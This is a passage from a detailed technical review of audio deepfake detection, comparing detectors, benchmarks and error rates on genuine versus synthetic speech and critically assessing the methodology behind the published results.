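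The four-layer detector had an EER of 4.94% on In-the-Wild, compared with 6.90% for an earlier detector by Xiao and Vu that used all the layers of the same frozen model. The choice of layers may not explain the whole gain, since the earlier detector also summed the scores of 25 separate classifiers. Other changes may also explain part of the much larger gap between 4.94% and Spoof-SUPERB's 20.1% for XLS-R, since Beheshti and colleagues trimmed silence, added echo and noise in training, and replaced simple averaging over time with learned weights.

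A more basic objection is that the researchers ranked the layers on the same collections they used for the final results. When they left out each collection in turn, layers 6 and 19 stayed in the top four every time, so the overlap probably had little effect on XLS-R's result. But someone without labelled examples from several sources could not repeat the ranking, and choosing layers by their results on familiar data can work badly. One choice had an EER of 0.39% on the 2019 development set but averaged 25.28% on the five less familiar collections.

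The detector's EER was 0.86% on the ASVspoof 5 development set and 11.03% on the evaluation set. Beheshti and colleagues attribute the difference to adversarial attacks, which are fakes with added distortions designed to fool detectors, and say the two sets otherwise share the same attacks. But Wang and colleagues, who built ASVspoof 5, list different attacks for the two sets and describe codec processing in the evaluation set, so adversarial distortion is only one possible cause.

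### Does the speaker's identity get in the way?

A pretrained model's features also describe who is speaking, which could mislead a detector if it learns to associate particular voices with fakes. In *SNAP*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this problem "speaker entanglement" and try to remove information about the speaker from the features before classification.

They average WavLM Large's 8th and 22nd layers over the clip and join them into one vector of 2,048 numbers. They then compute an average vector for each training speaker and find the five directions in which these averages differ most. SNAP removes the part of each clip's vector that lies along those directions:

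z′ = z − UUᵀz

Here z is the clip's vector and the columns of U are the five speaker directions. The back end is logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers and converts it into a probability. It has one weight per number plus a constant, 2,049 parameters in all.

SNAP, trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA, had an EER of 15.39% on In-the-Wild, compared with 22.22% for logistic regression on unmodified WavLM features. On ASVspoof 2021 DF, the figures were 5.42% and 8.38%. But the baseline used WavLM's last layer, while SNAP used layers 8 and 22. The choice of layer can itself change the error rate severalfold, so we can't tell from this comparison how much removing speaker information helped. A baseline using the same two layers would isolate that effect.

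Direct evidence of entanglement is also weak. Jung, Kim and colleagues scored how tightly clips cluster, from −1 to 1, where 0 means that groups overlap. In the unmodified features, clips scored only 0.026 when grouped by speaker, compared with 0.118 when grouped as genuine or fake. UniSpeech-SAT, which came second in Spoof-SUPERB, has a pretraining method designed to preserve speaker identity, so features can carry this information and still support good detection.

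A smaller test used two recent generators, CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS, and a test set of only 200 clips. When SNAP was trained on one generator and tested on the other, its EERs were 9.25% and 10.5%. After training on F5-TTS, SNAP's default threshold put nearly all the CosyVoice2 test clips in one class, so accuracy was 53.5% despite the low EER.

Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, looked for the same weakness in RawNet2 and the original AASIST, which have no pretraining. They devised a measure of how sensitive a decision is to the speaker, then used voice conversion to change the speaker in 500 genuine clips for each detector. Scores changed 19 to 31 times as much for the clips marked as sensitive as for the others. However, the measure is highest for clips near the decision threshold, where any disturbance has a large effect. Conversion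 also turns a genuine clip into a synthetic one, so a detector's score may change because it correctly detects synthetic speech.

### Silence, breaths and speech sounds

Xiao and colleagues measured how much a model's response to fakes overlaps with its response to other properties of a recording. They recorded which artificial neurons respond consistently to genuine and to fake speech, and treated the difference as a direction. They did the same for properties such as gender and silence, then calculated what share of the genuine–fake direction these other directions could account for, adjusting for the number of dimensions.

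In frozen XLS-R and HuBERT, gender accounted for less than 1.4% on every collection. Gender is only one part of a speaker's identity, but this result does not support the idea that voice characteristics dominate detection. Silence at the start and end of clips accounted for 14.1% in frozen XLS-R on ASVspoof 2019 LA, but only 0.3% on In-the-Wild. Silence's share on ASVspoof 2019 LA rose to 30.0% after fine-tuning on that dataset and to 18.6% after fine-tuning on the more varied ASVspoof 5. Even after post-training on a large collection of fakes, it was 22.1%. This fits Rubio and colleagues' finding that added silence disrupts detectors trained on the 2019 data. Xiao and colleagues warn that some of the share attributed to one property may be due to another that varies with it.

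Detectors with similar error rates can depend on different cues. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) built three detectors by adding a different back end to WavLM for each, then fine-tuned them on ASVspoof 5, with EERs between 3.98% and 5.26%. They calculated how much each 20-millisecond frame raised or lowered the score, compared with an average frame of genuine speech. Three researchers then listened to 100 recordings and labelled the most influential parts. The AASIST back end responded mainly to silence and background sound, SLS to word endings and missing frequencies, and CA-MHFA to individual speech sounds, especially "s". All three detectors treated natural breathing as evidence of genuine speech, but some fakes with convincing breaths passed as genuine.

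Staněk and colleagues tested these interpretations by altering the features. When they replaced most of the content of silent frames with average genuine silence, AASIST accepted 99.99% of fakes as genuine at its old threshold, SLS 47% and CA-MHFA 5.5%. AASIST's EER rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%, because the replacement pushed all its scores towards "genuine" but barely changed their order. With a new threshold, AASIST could still separate fakes from real speech without the original silence. Removing the loudest speech sounds raised AASIST's EER to 17.81% and left CA-MHFA's almost unchanged, the opposite of what one would expect from the labels. The researchers suggest that AASIST reacted to the edit itself and that CA-MHFA used other consonants instead, but they did not test either explanation.

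*Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) identifies which phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, coincide with the moments in speech that most influence a detector. On ASVspoof 5, several vowels, fricatives such as "s" and "f", and silence strongly influenced the detector. Their effects varied with the attack and the speaker, so there may be no fixed list of sounds that give a fake away.

*Profiling the Voice* (2026) uses phonemes to protect particular people. The method uses genuine recordings to build a statistical profile of how a person pronounces each phoneme. It then scores a new clip by how well it fits that profile, giving the most weight to the sounds the person pronounces most consistently. It also compares the voice as a whole. The test covered ten Chinese public figures, and each profile used 1% of the person's genuine recordings, an average of about 34 clips, or four minutes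 of speech.

With a front end already trained on fakes, the phoneme profile cut the EER from 21.13% to 11.37% in Chinese and from 13.97% to 7.24% on Famous Figures. A version that used reference speech without phoneme profiles had EERs of 14.95% and 9.62%, so most of the gain came from the reference speech itself. The genuine test clips came from the same pool of recordings as the reference speech, which may have made them easier to match. The method only works if the listener has genuine recordings of the supposed speaker.

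### Speech mixed with other sounds

Recordings often contain traffic, music or other background noise, which may itself be synthetic. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, compared four detectors on mixtures in which the speech and the background sound could each be real or fake. Two detectors used fine-tuned encoders, one XLS-R and the other taken from the speech recogniser Whisper. The other two used Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. One of these based its decision on the probabilities of the words "real" and "fake", and the other added a classification layer.

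All four models detected fake background sounds more easily than fake speech. XLS-R had an EER of 9.5% when only the background was fake and 21.2% when only the speech was. The word-based version of Qwen2-Audio had EERs of 12.9% and 23.3%, so a general audio language model had no advantage here.

The gap between speech and background came mostly from one speech generator, SoulX-Podcast, which was absent from the training data. EERs on its fakes ranged from 36.7% for XLS-R to 49.5% for one version of Qwen2-Audio, compared with 2.9% to 9.6% on fake speech from the two sources that were also in the training data. When the background was also fake, EERs for SoulX-Podcast fell to 16–20%, because the detectors could use the background as evidence. Because SoulX-Podcast was the only unfamiliar source, the experiment cannot show whether its conversational style, its method of generation or something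 else made its fakes harder to detect.

Ge and colleagues also muted one frequency band at a time. On fake speech, XLS-R did worst without everything below 800 hertz, where its EER rose to 32.5%. The detector with Whisper's encoder did worst without the band above 7,200 hertz, while both versions of Qwen2-Audio improved slightly without it. On fake backgrounds, all four detectors did worst without that top band. The detectors were not trained on filtered audio, so some of these changes may reflect unfamiliar sound quality rather than the loss of evidence in the muted band.

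## How well do detectors handle voice generators they have not met?

The high error rates on SoulX-Podcast fit a pattern that goes back to 2022, when Müller and colleagues ran the first widely cited test of detectors on fakes found online. They rebuilt twelve detector designs, none based on a pretrained speech model, and trained each on ASVspoof 2019 LA. They then tested them on In-the-Wild and on the 2019 evaluation set, which has new attack algorithms but the same kind of studio speech.

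RawGAT-ST, a detector similar to AASIST, did best on the studio speech, with an EER of 1.2%. On In-the-Wild its EER was 37.2%, and no design got below 33.9%. Many versions did worse than guessing, and the worst had an EER of 91.1%. Reversing that detector's scores would give an EER of 8.9%, so it could tell genuine speech from fake but had the two the wrong way round. It had presumably learned some difference between genuine and fake studio recordings that is reversed in online recordings.

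Training on more attack algorithms made almost no difference. When Müller and colleagues added the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set, with its 13 attacks, to RawNet2's training data, the EER on In-the-Wild fell only from 33.9% to 33.1%. They point out that the whole dataset draws on the same collection of studio recordings, VCTK, so the added clips contained new fakes but no new recording conditions.

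Pretrained front ends have since cut the error on this collection, to 11.2% for SSL-AASIST and 4.94% for Beheshti and colleagues' four-layer detector. But its fakes date from 2022 or earlier, so a low error on them does not guarantee a low error on fakes from newer generators.

### Clips that people could not judge

Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a harder test, partly because of where its clips came from. Users submitted them to TrueMedia.org. These users were mainly journalists and fact-checkers at first, and the general public joined in September 2024. Chandra and colleagues also added posts that X's Community Notes had flagged as possibly manipulated. People often submitted clips because they could not tell whether they were real, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample of online fakes.

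The researchers tested three open detectors without changing them: AASIST, RawNet2 and P3, which has a pretrained front end. They measured the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine clip as more genuine than a random fake. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUCs were high on the collections the detectors' designers had used, but on average 48% lower on Deepfake-Eval-2024. No open detector for audio, video or images had an AUC above 0.58 on it. Spoof-SUPERB's results on the same audio are equally poor, with EERs of 40% or more for all 20 models.

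The open detectors accept only four seconds of sound, so Chandra and colleagues cut the files into segments and scored each one. A segment of music or genuine speech from a fake file would presumably still be labelled fake. This may have made the open detectors look somewhat worse, but it is unlikely to explain why their performance fell to near chance.

The study also tested eight commercial audio detectors, in the versions on sale in December 2024, whose makers had not seen the test data. The best commercial systems did better than the open detectors. Fine-tuning the open detectors on 60% of the collection also improved their results, but neither they nor the commercial systems reached the accuracy of forensic analysts. Contracts with the vendors prevented the researchers from naming the company behind each result, so buyers cannot use the study to choose a product.

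The comparison with human experts is indirect, because the analysts also searched for the original recordings, read fact-checkers' articles and, where there was video, checked whether the lips matched the words. Chandra and colleagues inferred the analysts' accuracy from how often they agreed, although two analysts can agree and both be wrong. When the team leader re-labelled 342 audio items, 7.9% of the labels differed, but only 0.6% switched between "real" and "fake". The rest involved the label "unknown". Chandra and colleagues conclude that a detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy. However, they left out every clip labelled "unknown", which removed the cases the analysts could not decide.

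### Recent generators, unchanged detectors

*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight published detectors on ten voice generators, most of them newer than the detectors' training data. Seven of the generators are text-to-speech systems and three are voice-conversion systems, and eight of the ten date from 2025. The test set has 3,028 genuine clips and 4,600 fake clips in English and Spanish, plus ten processed copies of each fake clip, with changes such as added noise, compression or a different speed.

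The table gives EERs for all the fakes together, for the unprocessed fakes, and for fakes processed in each of two ways. The noise is 10 decibels quieter than the speech. AST is a transformer that takes a spectrogram as input, which is a picture of sound energy by time and frequency. ECAPA-TDNN is a speaker-verification model that was not trained on fakes.

| Detector | Training data | All fakes | Unprocessed | White noise | MP3 |
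|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | ASVspoof 5 | 29.0% | 26.7% | 17.4% | 48.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 39.2% | 41.0% | 32.3% | 42.5% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | VoxCeleb | 43.2% | 46.5% | 33.3% | 47.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | mixed fakes | 44.4% | 39.9% | 61.2% | 39.8% |
| RawNet2 | ASVspoof 2021 DF | 47.0% | 51.3% | 27.9% | 50.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | ASVspoof 5 | 51.5% | 52.6% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
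| wav2vec 2.0 "DF" | mixed fakes | 55.5% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 54.1% |
| AASIST2 | ASVspoof 2019 LA | 57.9% | 54.4% | 67.5% | 53.7% |

The lowest EER was 28.98%, and the four detectors based on wav2vec 2.0 ranged from 39% to 56%. Seed-VC, a voice-conversion system, was the hardest generator to detect, and every detector had an EER of at least 41% on it. Sharma and Wang suggest that Seed-VC sounds natural because it uses features from WavLM and Whisper, but they did not test this. A detector's EER can vary widely by generator. For example, ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 10.2% on GLM-TTS and 62.7% on OpenVoice.

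The noise and compression columns cannot show how well the detectors cope with either, because Sharma and Wang processed only the fakes. In the noise test, every noisy clip was fake and every genuine clip was free of added noise, so a detector's EER could fall or rise depending on whether it gives noisy recordings low or high scores. This could explain why white noise, which should make fakes harder to recognise, cut RawNet2's EER from 51.3% to 27.9%. The flaw also affects the overall figures, because processed copies make up 91% of the fakes. The main finding still holds in the column for unprocessed fakes, which is a better guide. The best EER there is 26.7%, and the wav2vec 2.0 detectors range from 40% to 54%.

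A second weakness is that all the genuine English clips come from LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobooks, and all the genuine Spanish ones from VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings. Every EER in the study compares fakes with these same clips, so a detector that wrongly gives low scores to parliamentary recordings will have a higher EER on every generator. Sharma and Wang give no separate results for the two languages, so the size of this effect is unknown. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* recommends testing fakes against several kinds of genuine speech for this reason.

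The detectors differ in training data as well as design, as Sharma and Wang acknowledge, so the ranking does not show which design is best. Two of them, AST and the wav2vec 2.0 detector, were trained on the same collection, ASVspoof 5. AST had an EER of 29.0% and the wav2vec 2.0 detector 51.5%, so using a pretrained speech model does not by itself make a detector reliable. But these results are for particular published versions, and carefully trained detectors built on the same kind of model do much better in other tests.

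### Commercial detectors at their own thresholds

Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, launched its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* in May 2026. The benchmark has produced some of the best published results on current generators. Its test set has 4,524 English clips averaging 4.8 seconds, half of them genuine. The fakes come from about 25 TTS and voice-cloning systems, including ElevenLabs, F5-TTS and Chatterbox. Podonos converted the clips to six file formats and published them, but kept the labels private.

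Podonos' *Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* requires each system to label every clip real or fake at its default threshold. The project's repository page explains that it leaves out the EER because nobody can set the ideal threshold in production. A detector whose scores shift on new audio, as SSL-AASIST's did on In-the-Wild, therefore loses accuracy on this benchmark.

*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reproduces Podonos' full results of 29 October 2026, which cover 28 systems. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, who wrote it, work for Neural Defend, the company in first place. Podonos' own summary gives the same number of systems, the same 99.93% accuracy for the winner and the same count of 13 systems above 95%. Podonos' June update, *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, has the same figures for every system it lists except Aurigin AI, whose accuracy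 rose from 96.75% in June to 98.21% in October.

The table shows 13 of the 28 systems.

| System | Type | Who ran it | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | commercial | vendor | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| deetech.ai | commercial | vendor | 99.56% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | commercial | vendor | 99.47% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
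| Hiya | commercial | vendor | 99.14% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | commercial | Podonos | 98.05% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| pellav2 | commercial, downloadable | vendor | 95.82% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Pindrop | commercial | vendor | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | commercial | Podonos | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | commercial | Podonos | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| NII AntiDeepfake | downloadable | Podonos | 70.47% | 0.4% | 58.6% |
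| wav2vec 2.0 (ASVspoof 2019 LA) | downloadable | Podonos | 62.89% | 13.4% | 60.8% |
| AST (ASVspoof 5) | downloadable | Podonos | 56.83% | 69.0% | 17.4% |
| AASIST (ASVspoof 2019 LA) | downloadable | Podonos | 48.17% | 52.6% | 51.1% |

ARCAS 290M made three errors in 4,524 clips, and a smaller version, ARCAS 90M, did equally well. Of the 11 downloadable systems, nine had accuracies between 47.6% and 62.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Some commercial products did badly too. Reality Defender's system flagged more than half of the genuine speech as synthetic. It rejected 17.2% of the files, including every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds, and its accuracy was calculated only on the rest.

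Private labels make it harder to tune a detector to the test, but this protection is incomplete. Podonos ran only three of the 18 commercial entries. The other vendors downloaded the clips, ran their own models and sent in the answers, so outsiders cannot confirm that a result came from the product on sale. The genuine half of the test also comes from the public collections VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS. A vendor could identify those clips by matching them against the originals, or could have trained on them for unrelated reasons. Nothing in the published results indicates that anyone cheated, but accepting the leading scores requires some trust in the vendors.

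Selective publication may also make detectors look better than they are. Under the October rules, a vendor can submit once a month and sees its result before deciding whether to publish. Between May and October, the best system's error rate fell from 1.95% to 0.07%, and the number of systems scoring above 95% rose from two to 13. Better detectors probably explain much of this change, but repeated attempts at an unchanged test and vendors' decisions to withhold some results may also have contributed.

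All three collections of genuine speech consist of people reading aloud, in studios or for audiobooks, with little background noise. A false-positive rate of 0.1% on such recordings does not predict the rate for someone talking in a car. Resemble AI had a higher false-positive rate on another leaderboard, DFBench, which also uses unseen test clips. It had the best overall accuracy there in 2025, at 96.7%, but wrongly flagged 5.6% of the genuine speech, compared with 0.7% and 2.5% for its two entries on the Podonos test. The genuine recordings are only one possible reason for the gap, because the detector versions may also differ.

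### One detector on fourteen test sets

A detector can do well on a single test set because that set happens to suit it. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a public leaderboard that runs each system on 14 test sets. These include most of the ASVspoof sets, In-the-Wild and several sets from ADD, a Chinese challenge series, some of which contain noisy or low-quality speech. Other sets contain less obvious kinds of fake. The fake clips in CodecFake, for example, are speech that a neural codec has encoded and decoded, which does not necessarily involve a cloned voice.

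The leaderboard reports two summary figures. The average EER is the mean of the 14 separate EERs, each calculated with its own best threshold. For the pooled EER, the organisers combine all the scores and find one threshold. A detector whose scores shift from one collection to the next can have a low average EER but a high pooled EER. The pooled EER also gives more weight to larger collections.

The following EERs come from a later snapshot, which *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) published with its own detector. SONAR contains fakes from recent TTS systems.

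| Test set | AASIST | SSL-AASIST | XLS-R with SLS | Modulate | Teffic-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 43.0% | 11.2% | 7.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 35.5% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| CodecFake | 51.1% | 43.4% | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| ADD 2022, Track 1 | 47.9% | 31.1% | 34.0% | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| SONAR | 57.5% | 46.1% | 24.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
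| Average of all 14 | 34.4% | 18.1% | 14.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Pooled | 32.8% | 19.6% | 16.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

All five detectors have an EER below 1% on ASVspoof 2019 LA, so that test no longer separates good detectors from bad ones. The first three were trained only on ASVspoof 2019, like nearly all the open systems that Dowerah and colleagues tested. A pretrained front end helped them a great deal on In-the-Wild and much less on CodecFake. *AUDDT* reports similarly uneven results for a wav2vec-based detector across 28 datasets, with high accuracy on older kinds of fakes and much lower accuracy on speech from diffusion models, a newer type of generator.

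The leading system depends on the measure. Modulate's *Deepfake Detection* (2026), a vendor's page, ranks its own product first on both average and pooled EER on 19 August 2026, with an average of 1.104%. However, Teffic-Audio has a lower pooled EER, 1.454% against Modulate's 1.586%, and a slightly higher average. Both systems lead the open detectors by much more than they differ from each other.

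MoLEx, another system on the leaderboard, has the lowest EER of all on In-the-Wild, 0.03%, but an EER of 32.4% on CodecFake, so a single result can mislead.

### A contest between generators and detectors

Leaderboards test detectors on fixed collections of fakes, but attackers can adapt. The ImageCLEF 2026 research competition came closer to simulating this by having teams submit both fakes and detectors. Each team that entered the generation task imitated 16 speakers in 480 clips, and the organisers scored the clips on sound quality and on how often they passed as genuine. Teams did not know in advance which generators or detectors their rivals would use.

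*Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) reports results for one team that entered both tasks. Its detector caught every fake the participants submitted, but it also flagged 11.25% of the held-out genuine recordings. A more lenient threshold would presumably have flagged fewer genuine recordings but missed some fakes. The same team won the generation task with speech from F5-TTS, a publicly available generator, to which it added one standard effect, a little echo. Those clips evaded the participants' detectors 61.4% of the time and the organisers' detectors 56.2% of the time.

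One detector in this contest caught every fake, while others missed more than half of the winning ones. The perfect result needs some caution because the team had trained its detector on 2,400 fakes from its own work on the generation task, so some of the fakes in the test were probably familiar.

The final scores of 0.95 for detection and 0.43 for generation are not comparable, though Kim and colleagues see an advantage for defenders in them. The generation score is evasion multiplied by audio quality. The winning entry's audio quality was 0.72, so it would have scored only 0.72 even if its clips had fooled every detector every time.

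### Why one test gives 1% and another 50%

Training makes a large difference even with the same underlying model. XLS-R with SLS, trained on ASVspoof 2019, has a pooled EER of 16.1% on Speech DF Arena. Lin and colleagues got 6.1% with an XLS-R of the same size, using their own training method and a different back end. For AASIST, which has no pretraining, their method cut the pooled EER from 32.8% to 15.7%. That is still more than ten times the error of Teffic-Audio, which uses the pretrained model w2v-BERT 2.0, so good training does not make up for a lack of pretraining.

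More recent training data is not enough either. AASIST3, a downloadable detector trained on ASVspoof 5, was 47.6% accurate on the Podonos test, slightly less than the original AASIST. But the gap between commercial and downloadable detectors does not depend on private data, since Lin and colleagues used only public collections.

Their experiments also help separate the effect of unfamiliar fakes from that of unfamiliar sound conditions. Training on clips drawn at random from 14 merged collections of fakes gave an EER of 1.4% on In-the-Wild but 19.7% on ASVspoof 5, whose clips have been through various codecs. Drawing equally from each generator and adding more genuine speech lowered the ASVspoof 5 figure to 13.6%. RawBoost did not help on that set, where the EER with it was 17.8%. A wider range of distortions, including echo, background noise, telephone and media codecs and lost data packets,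 cut it to 1.4%. The EER on In-the-Wild stayed between 1.2% and 1.4% throughout. A broad mix of fakes was therefore enough for In-the-Wild, but ASVspoof 5 also required training on degraded sound.

Sound conditions may also explain part of the gap between the Podonos results and those from the harder Deepfake-Eval-2024, whose clips come from social media and vary much more in content and style. Hiya, Pindrop, Hive and Reality Defender supplied detectors for both tests, but Deepfake-Eval-2024 had to anonymise its results, so outsiders cannot compare one company's results across the two. The tests were also almost two years apart.

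Some of the worst accuracy figures may be due to the choice of threshold. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, so the EER must lie between the two rates measured at any one threshold. For AASIST on the Podonos test, those rates are 52.6% and 51.1%, which puts its EER at 51–53%, so no change of threshold would make it useful there. NII AntiDeepfake, a research detector with much broader training, flagged 0.4% of the genuine clips and missed 58.6% of the fakes. Its EER could be anywhere between those two rates, and a different threshold might improve its accuracy considerably.

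Podonos attributes the accuracy of the weakest open detectors to the even split between real and fake clips, not to detection skill. The published rates support this for AASIST. For detectors that put nearly every clip in one class, the rates do not show whether the scores could separate real from fake clips at a different threshold. Either way, an operator using such a detector at its default threshold would get poor results. The threshold cannot explain the wav2vec 2.0 detectors' results in Sharma and Wang's test, because those results are EERs, which do not depend on a preset threshold.

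Overlap between training and test data can make a detector look better than it would be against unfamiliar material. Lin and colleagues trained Teffic-Audio on material from collections that also supply ten of the 14 test sets, though they note that many of these test sets use different generators or conditions from the matching training sets. All five test sets on which Teffic-Audio has the lowest EER of any system are among those ten. Its results of 1.3% on In-the-Wild and 0.3% on SONAR are stronger evidence that it can handle unfamiliar material, because neither collection was in its training data. However, the training data covered well over 100 generators, some of which may also have produced clips in these two test sets.

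The overlap between training and test generators is harder to measure for commercial systems. Resemble AI, which has two entries in the Podonos test, also makes Chatterbox, one of the generators used in that test, and could easily have trained its detectors on Chatterbox's output. Podonos has not published its full list of generators, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 25 were new to the detectors that caught them.

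## Why does a low error rate in the laboratory not carry over?

A detector can do badly on a new collection of fakes because they contain less evidence of synthesis, which makes them hard for any detector, or because they contain plenty of evidence of a kind it never learned to use. More varied training can fix only the second problem.

### Harder, or only different?

Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, separated these two explanations with one extra measurement. Let D be the collection a detector was trained on, D′ a new collection, and EER(A→B) the error rate after training on A and testing on B. Researchers usually compare EER(D→D) with EER(D→D′). Müller and colleagues also trained a copy of the detector on part of D′ and tested it on the rest. The rise in error then splits into two parts:

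EER(D→D′) − EER(D→D) = [EER(D′→D′) − EER(D→D)] + [EER(D→D′) − EER(D′→D′)]

The first bracket, the "hardness" part, is how much higher the error is on D′ than on D when the detector has trained on matching material in both cases. The second, the "difference" part, is the error added by training on the wrong collection.

The team applied this to four detectors, with ASVspoof 2019 LA as D. The table gives the results for the one built on wav2vec 2.0, in percentage points (rounding makes some rows add up imperfectly):

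| New test material | Total rise in EER | Hardness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 30.3 | 0.1 | 30.2 |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 14.2 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 11.8 | 0.6 | 11.2 |
| ASVspoof 2019 LA, cut to 0.25 seconds | 23.1 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

On In-the-Wild, the EER rose by 30.3 points. The copy trained on In-the-Wild did almost exactly as well there as the original did on ASVspoof 2019, so hardness accounts for only 0.1 points of the rise. For the other three detectors, the contribution from hardness was slightly negative. The last row shows that the method can detect hardness when it is present. A quarter of a second of speech contains little evidence however a detector is trained, and hardness accounted for half of the rise for the wav2vec 2.0 detector and 30.4 of 33.4 points for RawNet2.

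The test within D′ is the weak point, because its training and test clips share generators and speakers. Müller and colleagues had cut the fakes in In-the-Wild from 219 online files, averaging nearly five minutes each, and *Harder or Different?* describes no step to keep clips from one file on the same side of the split. A detector might therefore have done well by recognising the sound of particular files. Later results remove most of this doubt. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached an EER of 1.23% on In-the-Wild in *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, and Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) reached 0.80% in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*. Neither team trained on In-the-Wild clips, so the fakes must contain evidence that a detector can learn from other data.

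Careful training can evidently reduce the 30.2-point difference between the two collections, even without new data. Müller and colleagues trained all four detectors at a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the rate that Tak and colleagues used for XLS-R. SSL-AASIST, trained on the same collection at the lower rate, has an EER of 11.2% on In-the-Wild, a rise of about 11 points.

### Do recent generators leave less evidence?

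The fakes in In-the-Wild are too old to show whether newer synthetic speech is harder to detect, and most tests on newer generators can't show it either. In *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025), the lowest EER of any detector was 24.94% on speech from MaskGCT and 30.86% on speech from FireRedTTS-1S, although the best systems were below 2% on ASVspoof 2021 LA. The researchers describe generators of this type as the most difficult to detect. But the detectors were trained on other material, as were those in Sharma and Wang's tests of ten recent generators, so neither set of results shows whether the newer speech is harder to detect in itself or just different from the training data.

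Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, did make that measurement, for one generator. F5-TTS first generates a spectrogram from the text, then passes it to a vocoder. Shin and colleagues retrained the first stage against a "discriminator", a network that tries to tell generated spectrograms from those of real speech once both have passed through the same vocoder. No deepfake detector took part in this training. Automatic measures of naturalness, speaker similarity and intelligibility hardly changed, but the updated speech was harder for existing detectors. For XLS-R with SLS, the EER on LibriSpeech voices rose from 15.5% to 19.4%, and for a small version of AASIST it rose from 28.8% to 47.7%. (A change in loudness explains about half of the first rise and nearly two-thirds of the second.)

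They then continued training XLS-R with SLS on 2,580 genuine LibriSpeech utterances and a matching set of updated fakes, all from speakers who do not appear in the test. The EER fell from 19.4% to 1.7%, so nearly 18 points of the error arose because the test speech differed from the original training data. Training on VCTK voices instead still lowered the EER on LibriSpeech to 7.5%. The detector also improved on speech from the original F5-TTS, which was not included in the extra training.

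Despite the improvement, the LibriSpeech training raised the EER from 2.9% to 8.4% on ASVspoof 2021 LA and from 7.5% to 10.7% on In-the-Wild. The VCTK training raised it less.

The evidence for commercial generators is less direct. Huang and colleagues collected 5,000 fakes from each of nine commercial voice services, half in English and half in Chinese. The largest detector that Ge and colleagues had trained, on 74,000 hours of speech, caught only 39.9% of the clips from Qwen3. A detector half the size, which Huang and colleagues trained on 12,000 hours of more carefully balanced speech, caught 87.3%. Most Qwen3 clips therefore contain usable evidence that they are synthetic, even though a detector with very broad training missed most of them.

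Model size also mattered. With the same 12,000 hours, a smaller version with 300 million parameters caught fewer of the Qwen3 clips (55.9%). This is in some tension with the conclusion of *Harder or Different?* that larger models do little for unfamiliar fakes. However, the smaller version caught more of the ElevenLabs clips, 92.1% against 86.3%. The test contained only fakes and used one fixed threshold, so these differences may partly come from a general shift in scores.

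Deepfake-Eval-2024 is the collection most likely to be hard in its own right. XLS-R with one billion parameters, after Ge and colleagues' post-training, had an EER of about 26% on it. Fine-tuning on the collection's own training part cut this to 11.9%, so more than half of the error came from differences between the collection and the earlier training data. The remaining error is far higher than that on In-the-Wild, but not necessarily because the fakes were nearly perfect. These results are for four-second segments, some of which contain no speech, and the EER fell to 8.3% with 50-second segments. Some labels are probably also wrong, which causes errors that better training cannot remove.

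### Cues that work in only one collection

Part of the difference in error rates comes from "shortcuts", cues that separate genuine from fake clips in one collection but aren't reliably connected with synthesis. The best-known example in this field is the silence at the start of a recording.

In ASVspoof 2019 LA, genuine clips have longer pauses at the beginning and end than many of the fakes. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to how text-to-speech systems are trained. Developers usually trim silence from the training recordings, because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder, so the finished system produces speech with no pause at the beginning or end.

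To measure how well the opening silence alone distinguishes real from synthetic clips, the team trained a small neural network on only the length of that silence. It had an EER of 15.1% on the 2019 evaluation set. On the 2021 sets, which reuse much of the same material, its EERs were 19.9% for LA and 17.4% for DF. Testing a detector on a second collection can therefore fail to reveal that it relies on a shortcut if both collections have a common origin.

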